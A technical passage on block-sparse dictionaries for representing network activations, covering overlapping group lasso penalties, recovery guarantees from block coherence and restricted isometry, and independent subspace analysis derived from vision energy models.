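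Splitting a three-dimensional feature into single directions adds much more error than using a block for a one-dimensional feature. Per active feature, the error term is 12.7 with a block of three and 10.8 with one direction, so using a block for a one-dimensional feature adds 1.9. Using three single directions for a three-dimensional feature gives 32.4, which is 19.7 more than a block. By this count, blocks are better overall once about 9% of the active features are three-dimensional and the rest are one-dimensional. With the measurement formula, the break-even point is about 15%. Both percentages are rough because the constants in the bounds are unknown and differ between the methods.

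Larger blocks add more unnecessary error. If the same directions form 3,072 blocks of 16, the error term per active feature is 24.0, which is more than twice the figure for a single direction if the feature is one-dimensional, but still lower than the 32.4 for three separate directions. Most of the error term for a small block comes from finding it among thousands of others, so a spare coordinate or two adds little, whereas in a block of 16 most of it comes from the coordinates themselves.

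Fel and colleagues made a similar comparison on real activations from DINOv3, counting the bits needed to describe an activation with up to 20% of its variance left unexplained. The total includes the names of the active blocks, their codes, the residual and a share of the dictionary. For the dictionary above, naming 32 of 16,384 blocks takes about 330 bits, compared with about 998 for naming 96 of 49,152 directions. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary width and sparsity they tried, and the best block size was between two and four. This is good evidence that grouping suits DINOv3, though it may not suit every network. On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi found that a few coordinates from their blocks predicted the members of concept families better than a few SAE latents did at the same budget. But the blocks reconstructed the activations less well, as one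 would expect if many of the model's features were one-dimensional.

### Overlapping blocks

The results so far assume that each coefficient belongs to one block. But features in a network could share directions. For example, if weekdays and months shared a direction for calendar words, their blocks would overlap. *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) describes two penalties for overlapping blocks and calls them essentially complementary.

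The ordinary penalty adds up the lengths of all blocks, so a coefficient shared by several blocks counts in each of them. Jenatton, Audibert and Bach (2009), in *Structured Variable Selection with Sparsity-Inducing Norms*, proved that, under mild conditions, the coefficients this penalty sets to zero form a union of blocks. The nonzero coefficients are the ones outside that union, and they often make up only part of a block.

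The latent group lasso (Obozinski, Jacob and Vert, *Group Lasso with Overlaps*, 2011) instead represents the coefficient vector w as a sum of parts, one for each block, and penalizes their lengths. A coefficient shared by several blocks can stay nonzero as long as one of those blocks is active, so the nonzero coefficients form a union of blocks.

Three coefficients and two blocks, A = {1, 2} and B = {2, 3}, are enough to show the difference:

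| Blocks set to zero | Nonzero coefficients, ordinary penalty | Nonzero coefficients, latent group lasso |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| A | 3 | 2, 3 |
| B | 1 | 1, 2 |
| A and B | None | None |

The ordinary penalty can't select block A alone, because setting block B to zero also sets coefficient 2 to zero. For instance, if the coefficients before thresholding are (5, 1, 0) and the threshold is 2, the ordinary penalty gives (3, 0, 0). The latent group lasso gives (3.04, 0.61, 0), which has the same direction as the original. The ordinary penalty also counts coefficient 2 twice, so its value for (3, 4, 0) is 5 + 4 = 9, while the latent penalty is 5.

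Obozinski and colleagues show that their latent group lasso penalty is equivalent to giving each block its own copy of any shared predictor and then using the standard group lasso. In the block model of activations, each block already has its own directions, even where two subspaces intersect, so a dictionary of blocks behaves like the latent group lasso.

When blocks share directions, it is uncertain which block is responsible. If only coefficient 2 is nonzero, any division of it between blocks A and B, which share it, has the same penalty. If the blocks are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}, the best decomposition is never unique when all four coefficients are nonzero.

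The latent penalty also doesn't always use the fewest blocks. Suppose the blocks are the three possible pairs among three coefficients. Any two blocks are enough to represent the vector (1, 1, 1), but the penalty is at least 2.24 with two blocks and only 2.12 with all three. In a dictionary, l2,1 can therefore activate more blocks than there are features when their subspaces overlap. Obozinski and colleagues also warn that it may take a lot of data to rule out an inactive block that overlaps heavily with an active one.

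### Weights for blocks of different sizes

If features differ in dimension, we might offer both single directions and larger blocks and let the penalty choose. The outcome then depends on their weights. Suppose three coefficients can be active as singles, each with weight 1, or as one block of three with weight w:

- For (1, 0, 0), the penalty is 1 with a single and w with the block.
- For (1, 1, 0), it is 2 with singles and 1.41w with the block.
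- For (1, 1, 1), it is 3 with singles and 1.73w with the block.

Suppose a block of three coefficients has weight w, and each coefficient also has its own group with weight 1. If w is below 1, the block always has the smaller penalty and the single groups are never used. If w is above 1.73, the block is never used. Obozinski and colleagues show that between 1 and 1.41 the block can be used but prevents the selection of exactly two coefficients. Only weights between 1.41 and 1.73 allow every combination. The usual weight, √b for a block of size b, is 1.73 here, the upper limit of that range.

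The best weights also depend on the amount of data. Obozinski and colleagues simulated signals with 23 nonzero coefficients, 20 in one run and three in another. The available blocks were all runs of up to 20 neighbouring coefficients. They averaged the share of nonzero coefficients missed and the share of zeros wrongly selected, and reported this error at the best penalty strength. With 100 measurements and 100 coefficients, intermediate weights had an error of 1.5%, compared with 7.1% for weights of √b and 9.8% for equal weights. With 30 measurements and 300 coefficients, equal weights had the lowest error, 12.8%, compared with 39.6% for weights of √b. When data are scarce, selecting a large block roughly in the right place works better than searching for its exact boundaries.

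Obozinski and colleagues then used the method to predict from gene expression whether breast cancers would metastasize. With known biological pathways as blocks, its average error was about 32%, compared with 38% for the lasso. When the blocks were pairs of genes linked in an interaction network, both methods had an error of about 37%, so only the pathways carried useful information about which genes to select together. Obozinski and colleagues kept only pathways with fewer than 50 genes, because very large ones allowed too many genes into the model. They say that weights cannot correct for block sizes as different as 2 and 100.

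Nesting blocks inside each other weakens the theoretical guarantees. *Theoretical Properties of the Overlapping Groups Lasso* (2011) shows that some signals then have no unique decomposition. It also finds that when the blocks cannot express the true pattern of zeros, the estimates have the wrong asymptotic mean and select variables poorly, so more data alone would not fix this.

### Networks that mix one-dimensional and multidimensional features

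Blocks should fit the features in networks as much as in regression. The bounds do not carry over directly, because they assume that the dictionary and its blocks are known, and that the directions in any small set of blocks are far from linearly dependent. Random directions satisfy the second assumption when there are enough measurements, but a trained dictionary is not guaranteed to.

In a regression, a spare coordinate mostly picks up noise, but when the dictionary is being learned, filling that coordinate with another feature lowers the reconstruction error. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports this in synthetic data with 64 one-dimensional features and 64 curved ones. The dictionary had 256 blocks of three directions, twice as many blocks as features, yet some blocks each represented up to three one-dimensional features. Comparing k with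 r would not reveal this merging, because when all three features are active, they use every coordinate of the block and the fit looks perfect.

A dictionary with both single directions and blocks seems the natural remedy. A one-dimensional feature could have its own direction, and the weekdays could have a plane. The coding argument of Huang and colleagues, which allows separate code lengths for blocks and single coefficients, suggests that including both need not lengthen the codes much. If we reserve half the available codes for 16,384 blocks and half for 49,152 single directions, naming a unit of either kind takes just one bit more than it would without the other kind. The difficulty lies in training, since Jerpelea and Ananthram failed in every attempt to train a dictionary with mixed block sizes. If all blocks must have the same size, the arithmetic above favours a small one, because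 a spare coordinate does much less harm than splitting a feature, and a small block has less room for unrelated features.

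## Checking whether the active blocks can be identified

Even when a dictionary's blocks are the right size, we may not be able to tell which are active, because overlapping blocks can add up to the same activation in more than one way. To separate this problem from learning the dictionary, suppose we know every block exactly and x is a noiseless sum of contributions from s of them.

### When only one code fits

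If two codes with at most s active blocks produce the same activation, their difference has at most 2s active blocks and produces the zero vector. In *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, Eldar and Mishali (2008) use this to show that codes with s active blocks are unique exactly when no nonzero code with at most 2s active blocks produces zero. This means the directions of any 2s blocks must be linearly independent.

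Their example has three blocks of two directions each in four dimensions. Apart from scaling, the directions are:

- Block A: (−1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 3, 1)
- Block B: (0, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 0)
- Block C: (0, 0, 0, −1) and (1, 3, 1, 1)

The vector (1, 3, 3, 1) is the second direction of A minus the first of B. It is also the second direction of C minus twice the second of B. Both codes have two nonzero coordinates, so we can't tell which is right by counting coordinates. But any two of these blocks are linearly independent, so if we know that only one block is active, the code is unique. This rules out both codes above, since each uses two blocks.

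At most d directions can be linearly independent in d dimensions, so uniqueness requires 2sb ≤ d. For d = 768 and b = 3, this allows up to 128 active blocks. Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries with up to 384 active coordinates per activation, which is half of 768 and therefore within the limit. If we draw the dictionary at random and accept exceptions that have probability zero, the limit rises to 255 blocks, because the spans of two different sets of blocks then intersect only in a lower-dimensional subspace.

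But uniqueness doesn't help much in practice, because there are still far too many sets of blocks to try them all. And if two sets can produce nearly the same vector, a little noise is enough to make us mistake one for the other. To deal with both problems, we need a measure of how much the blocks overlap.

### Block coherence and sub-coherence

Eldar and colleagues use two measures, for dictionaries whose directions all have length one. Block coherence describes the overlap between blocks:

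μ_B = (1/b) × the largest ‖D_g D_hᵀ‖ over all pairs of different blocks

The double bars stand for the spectral norm, the greatest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. Sub-coherence, ν, measures the overlap inside blocks as the largest absolute inner product between two different directions of the same block.

If the directions in each block are perpendicular, ν is zero, and ‖D_g D_hᵀ‖ is the largest cosine between any vector in block g and any vector in block h. We call the maximum over all pairs of blocks σ, so σ = bμ_B. It is 0 if all blocks are perpendicular and 1 if two blocks share a direction. Eldar and Bölcskei (2008) note in *Block-Sparsity* that rotating a block's basis leaves its coherence with other blocks unchanged. They also assume perpendicular directions without loss of generality, since we can replace the directions of any block with a perpendicular basis of the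 same subspace. This changes the block's code but not whether the block is active.

### Block orthogonal matching pursuit

Block orthogonal matching pursuit finds the active blocks one at a time. It starts with the residual r = x and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the score ‖rD_gᵀ‖ of every block.
2. Add the block with the highest score to the list of chosen blocks.
3. Fit the codes of all chosen blocks to x together, by least squares.
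4. Subtract the resulting reconstruction from x to get the new residual.

Eldar and colleagues prove that this algorithm finds the true code in at most s rounds if

sb < ½ (1/μ_B + b − (b − 1)ν/μ_B)

Under the same condition, the true code also has the smallest l2,1 norm of all codes that reproduce x exactly, so l2,1 minimization finds it too. With perpendicular directions in each block, ν is zero and μ_B is σ/b, and dividing by b gives

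s < ½ (1 + 1/σ)

To prove the condition in this case, suppose the residual is a sum of contributions from the active blocks, rescaled so that the longest has length 1. The block with the longest contribution scores at least 1 − (s − 1)σ, because each of the other s − 1 contributions can cancel at most σ. An inactive block picks up at most σ from each of the s contributions, so it scores at most sσ. The algorithm therefore chooses an active block whenever sσ < 1 − (s − 1)σ, which is the condition above. The least-squares fit makes the new residual perpendicular to every chosen block, so the algorithm never chooses a block twice. The new residual is still a sum of contributions from active blocks, so the same argument applies to the next round. If the directions inside a block overlap, its score can fall by a further (b − 1)ν, which gives the extra term in the general condition.

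Under the condition, the active blocks can reproduce whatever an inactive block contributes to x at a lower total norm. Any code that uses inactive blocks to reproduce x therefore has a larger l2,1 norm than the true code, so l2,1 minimization does not select it.

The greedy choice can fail with only two active blocks. Suppose they contribute perpendicular unit vectors u and v, and an inactive block contains the unit vector 0.6u + 0.6v + 0.53w, where w is a unit vector perpendicular to both. The active blocks each score 1, but the inactive block scores 1.2, so the algorithm chooses it first. Here σ is 0.6, and the guarantee covers only one active block. If the algorithm may choose a third block, it can still add both active blocks and then fit the inactive block's code as zero.

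With perpendicular directions, we can also skip the joint fit and just subtract the residual's projection onto the chosen block. Eldar and colleagues prove that this method, block matching pursuit, also chooses only active blocks under the condition, but it converges more slowly. For s = 8 and σ = 0.062, the theorem guarantees that each step removes at least 7% of the squared residual, so reducing it to 1% of its initial value could take 63 steps.

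### The guarantee at the scale of a real dictionary

How small can σ be when the dictionary is overcomplete? A bound follows from the matrix DDᵀ, which holds the inner products of all Gb directions:

1. The diagonal entries of DDᵀ are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to Gb.
2. The directions lie in d dimensions, so at most d eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal, and is therefore at least (Gb)²/d. It is also the sum of the squares of all entries.
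3. If the directions in each block are perpendicular, the entries within blocks contribute Gb to this sum. At least Gb(Gb − d)/d remains for the G(G − 1) ordered pairs of different blocks.
4. Each pair contributes the sum of b squared singular values, none larger than σ², so at most bσ².

Combining these gives

σ² ≥ (Gb − d) / (d(G − 1))

For b = 1, this is the bound Eldar and colleagues quote for single directions. For d = 768, b = 3 and G = 16,384, the right-hand side is 48,384/12,582,144, so σ is at least 0.062. The guarantee then requires s < 8.56, so it covers at most 8 active blocks. The limit is also 8 for G = 4,096 and G = 32,768, so the number of blocks hardly matters. For large G, the lower bound on σ approaches √(b/d), so the number of active blocks covered grows only with the square root of the dimension.

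This is still better than ignoring the blocks, because the same calculation for 49,152 single directions gives a limit of 14 active directions, enough for only four blocks of three. Eldar and colleagues also combine the coordinate axes with a second basis, built from a Fourier matrix, to construct a smaller dictionary that comes close to the bound. At d = 768 and b = 3, it would have 512 blocks with σ = 1/16, and the guarantee would again cover 8 active blocks.

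Random blocks overlap much more than this. The largest cosine between two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space is typically about 0.09. But a dictionary of 16,384 blocks has 134 million pairs, and the pair that overlaps most should have a cosine of about 0.25. This would reduce the guarantee to two active blocks. Eldar and colleagues say that dividing a random Gaussian matrix into blocks does not generally give satisfactory thresholds.

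Fel and colleagues trained their dictionaries with 8, 16, 32 or 64 active blocks, and Jerpelea and Ananthram found that 64 worked best in their tests on DINOv3 and CLIP, another vision model. Even an ideal dictionary of this size would therefore have a guarantee only with 8 active blocks. Activations would need at least 24,400 dimensions for the guarantee to cover 64 active blocks in a dictionary of 16,384 blocks with three directions each.

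The guarantee is sufficient but not necessary, and it has to hold for the worst possible set of active blocks and the worst possible directions of their codes. Eldar and colleagues ran simulations with randomly drawn dictionaries and active blocks. In one setting, with 100 blocks of four directions in 40 dimensions, the guarantee can cover at most two active blocks. Block orthogonal matching pursuit recovered the signal significantly more often than the version for single directions. It improved slightly when they first made the directions in each block perpendicular, and it then also did significantly better than l2,1 minimization.

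### Block restricted isometry

Block coherence looks at two blocks at a time and assumes that all overlaps add up in the worst way. Eldar and Mishali instead consider many blocks together. A dictionary has the block restricted isometry property with constant δ_s if every code with at most s active blocks satisfies

(1 − δ_s)‖z‖² ≤ ‖zD‖² ≤ (1 + δ_s)‖z‖²

A small constant means the dictionary nearly preserves the length of such codes. The difference between two codes with s active blocks has at most 2s active blocks, so δ_2s limits how close together the dictionary can map two different codes. If δ_2s is below 1, the code is unique. If it is below √2 − 1, about 0.414, l2,1 minimization recovers the code exactly.

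The corresponding property for single directions is stricter because it must hold for every choice of coordinates. In the example with blocks A, B and C, the constant is 0.866 over all pairs of coordinates, but 0.289 over pairs within the same block. No constant below 1 works for every choice of four coordinates, while 0.966 works for every choice of two whole blocks. That is small enough to guarantee uniqueness with one active block, but too large for the theorem on l2,1 minimization to apply.

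Eldar and Mishali also prove that random dictionaries have the block property with high probability, and that this probability is substantially larger than for the ordinary property. The number of dimensions required grows roughly in proportion to s, compared with s² for the coherence guarantee, but this advantage does not yet show at d = 768. Huang and Zhang give a version for Gaussian matrices with explicit constants. For 16,384 blocks of three, their formula requires about 9,800 dimensions to bring δ_2s below 0.414 with one active block, and about 256,000 with 32. These constants are surely pessimistic, but better ones would not help much. By a standard estimate from random matrix theory, even a typical set of 2s random blocks exceeds the 0.414 limit once s reaches about 6, and the property has to hold for the worst set. The property is also hard to check, since computing the constant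 of a given dictionary is NP-hard in general, while computing σ only requires going through all pairs of blocks.

Eldar and Mishali's theorem extends to noisy activations. If the noise has length at most ε and δ_2s is 0.2, the error in the code is at most 8.5ε, plus a term that is zero if no more than s blocks are active. This is a weak guarantee for network activations. Fel and colleagues found that DINOv3 classification and segmentation get barely worse when 20% of the variance is missing. If a dictionary leaves that much variance unexplained and we treat the remainder as noise, ε is about 45% of the activation's length. The bound on the error is then 3.8 times the activation's length, whereas setting the whole code to zero would give an error of only about that length.

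### Typical codes instead of worst cases

In the worst case, the overlaps between an inactive block and the s active ones all point the same way, and the inactive block's score grows with s. If the overlaps point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel and the score grows only with √s, so many more blocks can be active and still be identified.

We can estimate the effect for l2,1 minimization. The true code has the smallest l2,1 norm if there is a vector p that meets two conditions. Its inner products with the directions of each active block must form a vector of length 1 that points the same way as the block's code, and its inner products with the directions of each inactive block must form a vector shorter than 1. If the s active blocks are nearly perpendicular, the shortest p that meets the first condition has a length of about √s. Its projection onto a random three-dimensional subspace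 of a 768-dimensional space is typically a sixteenth as long as p, and the longest projection among 16,384 such subspaces is about 0.17 times as long. The second condition therefore holds as long as 0.17√s is below 1. After a correction for overlaps among the active blocks, this gives a limit of roughly 30 active blocks, compared with two from the coherence of the same random dictionary. The true limit is higher, since another p may work when the shortest one fails.

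This estimate relies on a random dictionary. Average-case theorems can instead fix the dictionary and treat the code as random. They typically assume that every set of s blocks is equally likely to be active and that the codes point in independent random directions. For single directions, each coefficient is then equally likely to be positive or negative. These theorems allow recovery to fail for a small fraction of codes.

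Both assumptions are doubtful for a language model. A text that mentions a weekday is more likely than most to mention a month or a time of day, so some sets of blocks are active together far more often than others. The directions aren't random either, because a weekday code has only seven usual angles. If an inactive block overlaps with two blocks that are often active together, the resulting error will recur whenever those two are active together, so it won't be rare.

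Correlation between features does not always make them harder to recover. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's synthetic data, which has 128 dimensions and four active features per activation, the matching blocks explained 77% of a feature's variance on average, whether features occurred independently or were correlated. The coherence guarantee would cover only one or two active features here, so typical performance was much better than the worst case. In a trained network, though, features that occur together might also tend to overlap with the same third feature. The synthetic features had no such tendency because they lay in random subspaces.

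### Trained dictionaries and one-pass encoders

Dalili and Mahdavi assume in their model of how activations arise that the network's features satisfy s < ½(1 + 1/σ). With the 20 active blocks in their GPT-2 dictionary, this requires σ to be below 1/39. By the packing bound, a 768-dimensional space then has room for at most 139 six-dimensional features, only 11 more than would fit at right angles. If all features were one-dimensional, there could be at most 1,550. The assumption therefore rules out most of the superposition that makes an overcomplete dictionary necessary.

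Fel and colleagues are more cautious. They expect the subspaces of features that are active together to overlap little, because training pushes the network to reduce interference, but they have not measured this. They compare the expected structure to block restricted isometry. If they are right, the overlap between blocks that are often active together matters more than the largest overlap in the dictionary, and correlations between features could even make the blocks easier to identify.

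Another option is to train for the property. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses an approximate restricted isometry condition to prove that repeated training runs on the same data should yield nearly the same directions and codes. It finds that the common top-k SAE does not meet this standard, and that changes to the architecture and regularization bring it closer. It also shows that two runs can learn similar directions but assign different codes, so comparing dictionaries alone cannot establish that the runs agree. These results are for single directions, but the distinction between directions and codes matters just as much for blocks.

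Low coherence doesn't show that the blocks are the right ones. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks, where each pair ended up splitting one feature. Early in training, the overlap within a pair rose to about twice the level for random blocks, but by the end the two blocks were almost perpendicular. Such blocks are easy to tell apart by the coherence condition, yet each represents only part of a feature.

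The theorems also concern different algorithms from the encoders these dictionaries use. Block orthogonal matching pursuit recomputes the residual after choosing each block, so a strong feature stops interfering once the algorithm has found it. An encoder with a block top-k gate computes all scores from x and chooses all the blocks at once. Dalili and Mahdavi state that they do not prove that their encoder selects the correct blocks when several features are present.

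For an encoder that multiplies x by the transposed dictionary, as in the Grassmannian version of Fel and colleagues, we can adapt the proof above. Let m be the norm of the weakest active block's code and a the average norm over the active blocks. The weakest block has a score of at least m − σ(sa − m), and no inactive block scores more than σsa. The gate therefore selects every active block if

s < (m/a) × ½ (1 + 1/σ)

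If the weakest feature is half as strong as the average, the limit for the ideal dictionary falls from 8 active blocks to 4. Weak features do not lower the limit for matching pursuit, at least without noise.

Typical performance is again better, but it gets worse within the range of active blocks that researchers use. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 random blocks of three directions in 768 dimensions, and all active blocks are equally strong. By a rough calculation, a top-k gate with the correct k would select about one wrong block in every four activations when 16 blocks are active. With 32 active, about 6 of the selected blocks would be wrong, and with 64, more than half would be. A trained encoder and dictionary can do better if they learn to avoid interference. In a synthetic test by Fel and colleagues, blocks explained 93–97% of the variance of their features after a single pass.

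We can test whether a trained dictionary's active blocks can be identified by taking the codes that the encoder assigns to real activations, rebuilding artificial activations from them, and checking whether the encoder selects the same blocks again. This test keeps the dictionary's actual overlaps and the way its blocks occur together, which the average-case theorems replace with random choices. Running block orthogonal matching pursuit on the same artificial activations would show whether any errors come from the encoder's single pass or from the dictionary itself.

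## Learning subspaces from data with independent subspace analysis and energy pooling

The guarantees for finding active blocks assume that we already know the dictionary. Independent subspace analysis (ISA) instead learns the subspaces from unlabeled data. Its measure of a subspace's activity comes from vision research.

### The energy model

Many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges or stripes of one orientation. Simple cells behave roughly like linear filters, whose response is the inner product of the image with a fixed pattern of positive and negative weights. This response depends on phase, the position of the stripes relative to the weights. When a grating (a pattern of regular stripes) drifts past, a linear filter's response swings between positive and negative, passing through zero even though the grating is still there. Complex cells respond steadily to the same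 grating.

Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, showed how to build a steady response from two linear filters. Both filters are waves with the same frequency and orientation under the same bell-shaped window, but one is a cosine and the other a sine, which puts them a quarter of a cycle apart. Adelson and Bergen square the two responses, add them and call the result energy. For a grating of strength 2, idealized filters give these values:

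| Phase of the grating | Cosine filter | Sine filter | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 30° | 1.73 | 1 | 4 |
| 90° | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 180° | −2 | 0 | 4 |

The energy is always 4 because cos² + sin² = 1. A shift of 180 degrees swaps the light and dark stripes, so the energy is the same for a white-to-black edge as for a black-to-white one. Adelson and Bergen studied motion, and their filters extended over time as well as space, so the energy was high only for movement in one direction.

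In block model terms, the two filter responses are the code of a block with b = 2. The energy is the squared block norm, and the phase is the angle of the code.

The energy is constant only if the filters are exactly a quarter of a cycle apart. If their phases differ by δ, the energy for a grating of strength 1 and phase φ is 1 + cos δ · cos(2φ − δ). When δ = 60°, the energy varies between 0.5 and 1.5 as the grating drifts.

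### From invariant subspaces to independent ones

Adelson and Bergen chose their filters by hand. Kohonen (1996) learned them in *Emergence of invariant-feature detectors in the adaptive-subspace self-organizing map*, without assuming that they are sines, cosines or any other particular function. In his method, a feature is a linear subspace, and the feature's value is the length, or squared length, of the data point's projection onto that subspace.

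This value also measures how well the subspace approximates the data point. For example, the vector (3, 4, 12) has length 13. Its projection onto the plane of the first two coordinates has length 5, and its distance from the plane is 12. The squares of the projection length and the distance add up to the squared length of the vector (5² + 12² = 13²), so for a vector of a given length, a longer projection means a smaller distance.

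Kohonen's network consists of modules that each have their own subspace and compete for the inputs. Rotating or zooming the pictures during training produces different filters, and each module specializes in a restricted class of transformations. But Hyvärinen and Hoyer point out that the network learned shift invariance only when consecutive patches came from nearby places in the image. The network therefore relied on the order of the patches to determine which ones belonged together.

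The other ingredient of ISA comes from independent component analysis (ICA). ICA describes each data point as a sum of directions with statistically independent coefficients, and it can find the directions from the data alone if the coefficients are not normally distributed. In 1998, Cardoso extended this to multidimensional ICA, which groups the coefficients into small sets that must be independent of each other, though coefficients within a set may be dependent. Cardoso used it to model electrical recordings of the heartbeats of a mother and her unborn child, with a two-dimensional component for the mother and a one-dimensional component for the child.

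Multidimensional ICA does not specify how the coefficients within a block depend on each other. Hyvärinen and Hoyer combined it with Kohonen's principle by assuming that the probability of a block's coefficients depends only on the length of the vector they form. Rotating the basis within a block then leaves the probability unchanged, as it should if the basic unit is the subspace rather than the individual basis vectors.

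### Whitening and the likelihood

ISA starts by whitening the data. We subtract the mean, rotate the data to its principal components and divide each component by its standard deviation. The result is a vector y whose n coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one. Let W_g be the b × n matrix whose rows are the filters of block g. The code of the block is

z_g = y W_gᵀ

and there are exactly enough blocks to fill the space, so Gb = n.

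We also require the filter outputs to be uncorrelated and have variance one. Without this constraint, two filters in the same block could become identical, and the block would lose a dimension. Because y is white, the covariance between the outputs of two filters is the inner product of the filters, so the constraint makes all filters perpendicular and of length one. Every such set of filters fits the variances and correlations of the data equally well, so choosing among these sets requires other statistics.

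ISA makes this choice by maximum likelihood. Let h be the logarithm of the probability density of a block's code, written as a function of the squared norm. For T data points, the log-likelihood is

log L = Σ_t Σ_g h(‖z_g‖²) + T log |det W|

where W stacks the filters of all blocks and the first sum runs over the data points. The last term is zero because the determinant of an orthogonal matrix is 1 or −1. Hyvärinen and Hoyer suggest the function

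h(u) = −α√u + β

which describes a block whose norm is usually close to zero and occasionally large. They argue that this suits photographs, since the projections of image patches onto practically any subspace have this kind of distribution. For the coordinates to have variance one, α must be √(b + 1), which is close to the weight of √b in the group lasso.

Gradient ascent on this likelihood alternates between two operations:

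1. From each filter w_i in block g, subtract a small multiple of the average of (z_gi / ‖z_g‖) y over the data, where z_gi is the output of that filter.
2. Make the filters perpendicular again by replacing W with (WWᵀ)^(−1/2) W.

The codes (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both have multipliers of 0.6 and 0.8, so the pressure to shorten a code does not depend on its length. The block soft-threshold likewise removes the same amount from long and short codes. The multipliers are undefined when a code is zero, so implementations smooth the square root, as Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer (2009) do in their experiments in *Natural Image Statistics*.

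Under this density, the coordinates of a block are uncorrelated but not independent. If one is far from zero, the others are also likely to be, in either direction. For b = 2, the squares of the two coordinates have a correlation of 1/6. Hyvärinen and colleagues use the central limit theorem to explain why maximizing sparseness finds such coordinates. The sum of independent filters' energies is closer to a normal distribution, and so less sparse, than the individual energies. If the energies rise and fall together, adding them reduces sparseness little or not at all. The likelihood is therefore higher when filters with correlated energies share a block.

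### The same penalty as the group lasso

With Hyvärinen and Hoyer's choice of h, maximizing the likelihood means minimizing

Σ_t Σ_g ‖y_t W_gᵀ‖

over all orthogonal W. This is the mixed norm l2,1 of the filter outputs, added up over the data.

Suppose feature A occupies the first two coordinates and feature B the last two. Only A is present, and the outputs are (3, 4, 0, 0). If the blocks match the features, the sum of the norms is 5 + 0 = 5. If one block contains coordinates 1 and 3 and the other 2 and 4, the sum is 3 + 4 = 7. The squares add up to 25 either way, because rotating the filters does not change the total energy. With that total fixed, the sum of the norms is lowest when the energy is concentrated in few blocks.

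The method needs features to be absent much of the time. If A and B were always present with norm 5 and independent, evenly distributed angles, the correct blocks would give a sum of norms of 10 for every data point, while the incorrect blocks would give about 9.6 on average. Minimizing the mixed norm would then select the wrong blocks. Features in language models are probably sparse enough to avoid this problem.

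The group lasso belongs to a synthesis model. Given a dictionary, it finds a code that reconstructs the data point with a low penalty. ISA is an analysis model, so the filters determine the code directly, and the penalty is used to choose the filters instead.

Group-sparse coding and ISA nearly coincide when the dictionary is orthogonal. The group lasso can then be solved with one pass of block soft-thresholding. A block whose filter output has length r contributes λr − λ²/2 to the minimum loss if r is greater than λ, and r²/2 otherwise. Learning an orthogonal dictionary with the group lasso therefore minimizes a function that grows linearly with r except near zero, where it is rounded, like the smoothed square root in ISA. As λ approaches zero, the two objectives favour the same subspaces.

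When a dictionary is overcomplete, with more filters than input dimensions, a synthesis model can still search for a code, but ISA cannot satisfy its constraint that all filters be perpendicular. The Grassmannian featurizer of Fel and colleagues combines elements of both approaches. It keeps the filters within each block perpendicular, as in ISA, but lets different blocks overlap.

### What ISA learned from photographs

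Hyvärinen and Hoyer took patches of 16 × 16 pixels from random places in black-and-white photographs of animals, meadows and forests. They subtracted each patch's average brightness, then reduced the dimension. The four directions in each of the 40 subspaces were striped patches with similar orientations, frequencies and positions, but considerably different phases. Each subspace was a generalized version of Adelson and Bergen's pair of filters. Four dimensions gave much better shift invariance than two.

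The patches came from random places, so their order contained no information. Static images are therefore enough to learn phase invariance, without the sequences of nearby patches that Kohonen used.

ISA could have learned subspaces invariant to orientation instead of phase, because a plane can also represent an edge at any orientation. If f_x and f_y are the horizontal and vertical derivatives of a round, bell-shaped spot, then cos θ · f_x + sin θ · f_y is the same edge detector turned by the angle θ. Vision researchers call such filters steerable. For photographs, though, the likelihood favoured subspaces invariant to phase.

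Hyvärinen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50,000 patches of 32 × 32 pixels, reduced to 256 dimensions and divided into 64 subspaces of four. They first found the grating that produced the most energy in each subspace, summing the responses over all phases. They then varied its frequency, orientation and phase one at a time. The ten sparsest subspaces were selective for frequency and orientation but much less so for phase. Their sensitivity to phase ranged from almost none to partial. Within a subspace, the filters' preferred orientations were strongly correlated, but their phases were unrelated.

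A single ICA filter can be as selective for orientation and frequency as an ISA subspace, but it cannot be invariant to phase. Its response to a drifting grating is a sine wave, which passes through zero twice per cycle. If the stripes repeat every eight pixels, moving the grating by two pixels shifts its phase by 90 degrees. The response of a filter that was at its maximum then falls to zero, while the energy of an ideal pair does not change. ISA subspaces have only limited invariance to larger shifts, because a small pattern eventually moves out of the region the filters cover.

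A steady response to different phases can arise without learning. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that adding the squares of filters with random weights often gives a similar result. The square of a sine wave is a constant plus a wave of twice the frequency, and when several filters have different phases, these waves largely cancel. Learning is needed to combine phase invariance with selectivity for orientation and frequency. Similarly, when a block in a neural network has the same norm for all seven weekdays, this is evidence of a weekday feature only if the norm is much lower for other text.

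The subspaces were not fully independent either. The model requires squared filter outputs from different subspaces to be uncorrelated, but they were still correlated, though much less strongly than those within the same subspace. ISA finds the most independent subspaces of the chosen size, whether or not independent ones exist.

### Subspaces or a shared scale

Differences in contrast between patches can also produce correlated energies, because high contrast makes all filter outputs larger at once. Suppose that each output is an independent normal variable multiplied by the contrast of the patch, which is 1 or 3 with equal probability. The squares of any two outputs then have a correlation of 0.16, almost the same as the 1/6 within a two-dimensional ISA block. But these data contain no subspaces, and every way of grouping the filters is equally good.

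To separate the two explanations, we can remove differences in contrast before fitting the model. This is known as contrast gain control, and its simplest version divides each patch by its length. Sinz, Simoncelli and Bethge (2009), in *Hierarchical Modeling of Local Image Features through Lp-Nested Symmetric Distributions*, compared models of 8 × 8 patches with and without it. They used ten pairs of training and test sets, each with 100,000 patches. After they removed the average brightness, 63 dimensions remained, so one subspace in each ISA model had one dimension fewer than the others. The scores are the average negative log-likelihood per dimension on the test patches, and lower is better:

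| Model | Whitened only | With contrast gain control |
|---|---|---|
| One norm for the whole patch | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| ISA with 2 subspaces of 32 dimensions | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| ISA with 4 subspaces of 16 | 1.43 | 1.39 |
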